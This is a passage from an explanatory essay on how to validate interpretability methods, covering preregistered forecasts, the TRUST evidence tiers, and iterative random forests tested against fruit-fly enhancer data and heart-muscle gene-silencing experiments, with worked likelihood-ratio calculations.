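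Safe forecasts are harder to detect, because they can be precise. In Modgil's third study, the network was built so that information about the flow's strength could reach the output only through the code that contained the dials, so the strength dial's five successes out of five are less impressive than the shape dial's three. Researchers could measure how safe a forecast is by registering an estimate of its chance of success from someone who hasn't used the method. If that estimate is a well-founded 90%, a success can favour the method by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Modgil's registration included probabilities, with 60% for a full pass, but they came from the AI coding agent that helped to run the study, so they are not an outside forecast.

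### Exploratory work

Vaccaro also considers the objection that compulsory registration would discourage accidental discoveries. Researchers have made some important findings about AI by following up unexpected behaviour, and they couldn't have registered a hypothesis about it beforehand. Registration can also oblige researchers to carry out an analysis they have since realised is poor. *Reproducibility* cites evidence that registration makes projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

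Vaccaro replies that registration allows exploration but requires researchers to label it. A surprising result gains credibility if they report it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study. Modgil took this approach after a network included for comparison in the first study unexpectedly made enstrophy prominent. Modgil explored the result on new data, found that it did not depend on predicting the future, and registered the forecasts about autoencoders that the second study tested.

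The objection still has some force. Sion learned far more from the unregistered diagnosis than from the sealed test, and a journal that accepted only registered results would have excluded the more useful part of the paper. It seems reasonable to require registration when researchers claim that a method forecast a result, and to require only accurate labels for everything else.

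## Blinded experts and laboratory experiments

Researchers can check a forecast about a model by running the model. But many scientists use models to study something else, such as genes or the brain, and want an interpretability method to lead them to discoveries about it. They need evidence from outside the model, such as experts' judgements or laboratory results, to test whether the method does so.

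Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST for grading methods by such evidence. It has five tiers, and each demands stronger independent evidence than the one before:

| Tier | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model is accurate, the method describes it faithfully, and the explanation is useful for a stated task |
| 2. Expert grounding | Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, preferably blinded and with negative controls |
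| 3. Shared understanding | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and everyone involved understands them in the same way |
| 4. Transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers |
| 5. Prospective validation | The explanation suggests a new experiment or trial, and the result confirms it |

Sanchez and Yu rank prospective validation highest because they see new, usable knowledge as the ultimate goal of interpretability. It also prevents researchers from fitting a method to the result, which doesn't exist yet.

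Their main case is iterative random forests, which Yu helped develop. They say the method inspired the framework's core principles, so its high grades are weak evidence that the tiers measure the right things.

### How iterative random forests find interactions

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the level of some protein is above a threshold. A random forest combines hundreds of trees, each grown with some randomness. Two features interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Features that often appear on the same path through a tree may interact.

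Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, search for these candidates in three steps:

1. Grow a forest, measure how much each feature helps it to classify, and grow another forest that tries the helpful features more often. Repeat this a few times.
2. Pick several paths at random that lead to the same class, and keep only the features that all of them share. Do this many times.
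3. Repeat the search on 10 to 30 resampled versions of the data. An interaction's stability score is the share of these versions in which it turns up.

The second step works because common combinations survive it much more often than rare ones. A combination found on 80% of paths survives an intersection of five paths with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For a combination found on 20% of paths, the probability is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. In 500 such intersections, the first would survive about 164 times and the second would probably never survive.

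Basu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with planted rules. In many settings it recovered whole rules of up to eight features, while ordinary random forests rarely recovered interactions of more than two. Behr, Wang and colleagues later added theoretical support for the method on data that follow on-off rules of this kind, in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests* (2022).

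### Fruit-fly enhancers

Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. Basu and colleagues trained forests on 3,912 stretches of fruit-fly DNA to identify which were active enhancers in the early embryo, using measurements of the proteins bound to each. Twenty pairs of gene-regulating proteins had stability scores above one half. Earlier studies had reported physical interactions between the proteins in 16 of these 20 pairs.

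This check is retrospective, although the forests were not trained on the literature. Biologists have studied these proteins intensively, so the check's value depends on what share of randomly chosen pairs would also have been in the literature. If that share were 30%, a random set of 20 pairs would include 16 or more known ones less than once in 100,000 tries, but if it were 70%, this would happen about 24% of the time. Basu and colleagues caution that the interactions they find need not be physical, so the comparison tests a slightly different claim from the one drawn from the method.

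A later version of the method also tracks whether high or low values of a feature matter. In another retrospective check, reported in *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018), this version recovered every link in a well-known network of fly genes with the correct sign.

Sanchez and Yu count the 80% towards the fifth tier, but by their own definition it belongs in a lower one, because the published experiments came before the method. The forests did identify combinations of proteins that could be used to make a real forecast. Where little of the protein Krüppel was bound, fewer than 10% of the DNA stretches were active, whatever the levels of two other proteins, Giant and Zelda. Where all three were plentiful, up to 60% were active. A laboratory could block Krüppel and see whether stretches of the second kind switch off. Basu and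 colleagues proposed such combinations as candidates for follow-up work.

### Heart muscle and the blinded review

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of genes whose interaction (epistasis) thickens the heart's main pumping chamber. They used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Conventional genetic screening reduced 15 million variants to 1,405, and the researchers trained random forests on these to distinguish people with a heavy chamber from people with a light one.

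The forests were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tang (2023), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Reliable Hypothesis Generation in Biomedical Problems*, reports that the team had first tried to predict a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of thickened heart muscle, but abandoned the attempt because no model did better than guessing. For chamber weight, the method recommended three interactions, which paired the gene CCDC141 with IGF1R, with TTN and with a region near TNKS.

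According to Sanchez and Yu, cardiovascular biologists then did a blinded review of the findings, with mid-ranked and random interactions as negative controls. Blinding matters because an expert who knows that a model selected a pair of genes can usually think of a reason for it. The random interactions show how often experts find a meaningless pair plausible. The mid-ranked ones are a harder comparison because they came through the same screening and forests as the top pairs. If experts prefer the top pairs to random ones but not to mid-ranked ones, the ranking has added little.

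Suppose a biologist sees five top-ranked, five mid-ranked and five random pairs in mixed order, and picks the five most plausible. Of the 3,003 possible choices, 51 include at least four top-ranked pairs, so a biologist picking at random would make one of those choices about 1.7% of the time. Sanchez and Yu don't report how the biologists rated each group, so their review can't yet count for or against the method.

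Even a good result would show only that the findings agree with what biologists already believe, and those beliefs are an outside forecast that may be wrong. The conventional screens had found no significant variants for IGF1R, so a biologist who relied on known associations might have marked down the method's top pair, CCDC141 and IGF1R, and approved of TTN, which earlier studies had linked to heart mass.

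### Silencing the genes

The researchers chose which findings to test by combining the method's recommendations with expert knowledge. They grew heart muscle cells from the stem cells of a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and from healthy donors, and silenced three single genes and two pairs. They then measured the cells' diameters, comparing them with cells that had received a scrambled, inactive version of the treatment:

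| Silenced | Change in median diameter, healthy cells | Change in median diameter, diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | No significant change | −3.2% |
| IGF1R | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| CCDC141 and IGF1R | −9.3% | −8.5% |
| CCDC141 and TTN | −5.8% | −3.3% |

(Silencing TTN alone shrank healthy cells more than silencing CCDC141 did, while in diseased cells the order was reversed.)

Wang and colleagues report that both pairs had non-additive effects in both kinds of cell, with p-values below 0.0001. This is clear for CCDC141 and IGF1R in healthy cells, because silencing CCDC141 had no effect alone but added to the effect of silencing IGF1R. It is less obvious in diseased cells, because the separate reductions of 3.2% and 5.3% add up to the 8.5% that the pair produced. The interaction may be clearer in the largest diseased cells. Tang found that silencing this pair had a non-additive effect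 on the 90th percentile of diameter, lowering it by 14.4%.

Sanchez and Yu report success for four out of five "gene and gene interactions" but don't say which one failed. The five are probably the three genes and two pairs. The failure may be CCDC141 alone, since silencing it had no effect on healthy cells. The method specialises in finding interactions, and both pairs tested were confirmed. The third recommended pair was not silenced.

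Two successes are not much evidence. If half of all pairs of heart genes would pass such a test, two random pairs would both pass a quarter of the time. The proportion could be high, because each condition involved between 13,000 and 52,000 cells, enough to make even a slight departure from additivity statistically significant. The scrambled treatment controls for the silencing procedure but not for the choice of genes. To control for that, the researchers would also have had to silence mid-ranked and random pairs, like those included in the blinded review. Having experts help choose the pairs probably also raised the success rate, so they deserve some of the credit.

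Stanford Medicine (2026) says the study established gene interactions as a key driver of thickened heart muscle. That claim goes beyond the evidence from two pairs of genes in cultured cells. Wang and colleagues note that they studied people of a single ancestry and could not repeat the genetic analysis elsewhere, because no other large population study combines heart scans with genetic data.

### Grades for language-model methods

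Sanchez and Yu grade three other methods more briefly, all of which involve language models:

| Tier | Iterative random forests | Generative causal testing | CD-T | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Shared understanding | Robust | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
| 4. Transferability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
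| 5. Prospective validation | Robust | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

CD-T finds the attention heads that matter to a model and the words they attend to. Researchers applied it to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists found that it highlighted medically relevant words, but Sanchez and Yu object that a circuit of attention heads is not a clinical reason, and that nobody has shown that doctors can reliably translate one into the other. SPEX masks parts of a prompt to find combinations that affect the answer. Its findings were about 20% more faithful than those of methods that score each part separately, but the human annotations used to check it were lists of words that didn't record combinations.

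Generative causal testing starts with a model that predicts brain activity from text. The method finds the phrases that the model predicts will most excite a brain region, and a language model summarises them as a theme, such as body parts. The language model then writes a story on that theme, and researchers measure whether the region responds to it. This is a real forecast about the brain and earns the top grade on the fifth tier, although success rates varied and were generally below 80%.

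The same method gets only a partial grade on the first tier because the language model's summary may oversimplify or invent what the brain model responds to. An explanation can therefore predict the world well even if its description of the model is doubtful. The grades warrant some caution because Yu co-authored the work that introduced all four methods. "Unaddressed" means that nobody has tried the test, not that the method failed it.

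### A claim about biology and a claim about the model

When silencing two genes together has a non-additive effect, it confirms a claim about heart cells. It supports the attribution method only if two further things are true: the model had learned the real relation, and the method reported what the model had learned. Sanchez and Yu's first tier treats these as separate requirements, but a laboratory result tests them together:

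| | The method reports what the model learned | The method reports something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The model learned a true relation** | Success is likely, and both deserve credit | Failure is likely, and people may wrongly reject a good model |
| **The model learned a false relation** | Failure is likely, and people may wrongly reject a faithful method | Failure is likely, but a lucky success gives both undeserved credit |

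The lower left case is common outside biology. Suppose a lender's model wrongly treats some harmless detail as a sign that applicants won't repay. A faithful explanation will identify that detail, and a field trial will find that it is unrelated to repayment. The explanation then fails the fifth tier, even though it shows the lender exactly what is wrong with the model. Prospective validation is therefore a sensible top tier for a scientist who wants discoveries, but not for an engineer who wants to find a model's mistakes.

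A rough calculation shows how strongly a laboratory success supports a method's faithfulness. Suppose an experiment confirms a claim 90% of the time if the model is right and the method faithful, and 20% of the time otherwise. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, a faithful method will succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio in favour of faithfulness is about 2.8. If the model has only a 10% chance of being right, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a failure is almost no evidence against the method (its ratio is 0.91). If experts choose such promising genes that 60% of claims succeed even when the model is wrong or the method unfaithful, a success has a ratio of only 1.25, even when the model has a 50% chance of being right. The heart study had both a weak model and expert selection.

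That study has a further gap, because the forests could learn only statistical epistasis, while silencing genes tests functional epistasis. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* distinguishes the two. In functional epistasis, genes affect each other's workings inside cells. In statistical epistasis, the effects of variants across a population don't add up, and the size of the interaction depends on how common the variants are. Either kind can occur without the other being noticeable.

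CCDC141 and TTN are also neighbours on the same chromosome, and people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a model can pick out the wrong gene. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the squared correlation between any two selected variants was below 0.6, which still allows a correlation of up to 0.77. They also found that the interacting variants lay farther apart than expected by chance, which is more reassuring. But the experiment could have succeeded even if the forests had picked out the wrong gene, because both genes affect heart muscle cells.

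### Testing the model as well

To separate these cases, researchers need to test the attribution on the model itself. For an interaction between two features, they can run the model on four versions of the same input and calculate

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

where f is the model's output. If the effects simply add up, the result is zero.

Two variants can share a path in a tree without interacting. Suppose a tree gives a 10% chance of a heavy heart to people with neither variant, 30% to people with either one, and 50% to people with both. The tree must test for both variants on every path, so a search of its paths would flag the pair. But 50 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 0, so the model has learned no interaction. If it gave 70% to people with both, the result would be 20 points, and the claim that the model had learned an interaction would be correct.

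For the heart study, the researchers would change all the variants belonging to a gene together, because if they changed only one, the forest could still get much the same information from a correlated neighbour. They would do the same for mid-ranked and random pairs, and decide beforehand how much larger the top pairs' results must be than the others'. Forests run quickly, so this would take far less time than growing heart cells.

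The existing checks don't replace this test. Sanchez and Yu cite the resampling step as evidence that iterative random forests describe the model accurately, but a method could misdescribe the model in the same way on every resample. Tang used 5,000 people held out from training to check whether the importance scores differed between heavy and light hearts. This shows that the scores are related to heart weight, but not that the forest's output depends non-additively on the two genes. Simulations come closer to replacing the test. Sanchez and Yu report that the heart study's version of the method kept false alarms under control when the simulated genes had purely additive effects. This is good evidence about the whole procedure if real genetic data resemble the simulations.

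With both results, researchers can distinguish most of the cases. If the pair interacts in the model but not in the cells, the method has described the model correctly, and the error lies in the model or the experiment. If the pair interacts in the cells but not in the model, the biologists have made a discovery, but the method should get no credit for explaining the model, because it was wrong about it. If the pair interacts in neither, the method has failed, though the model may still have learned something true that the method missed.
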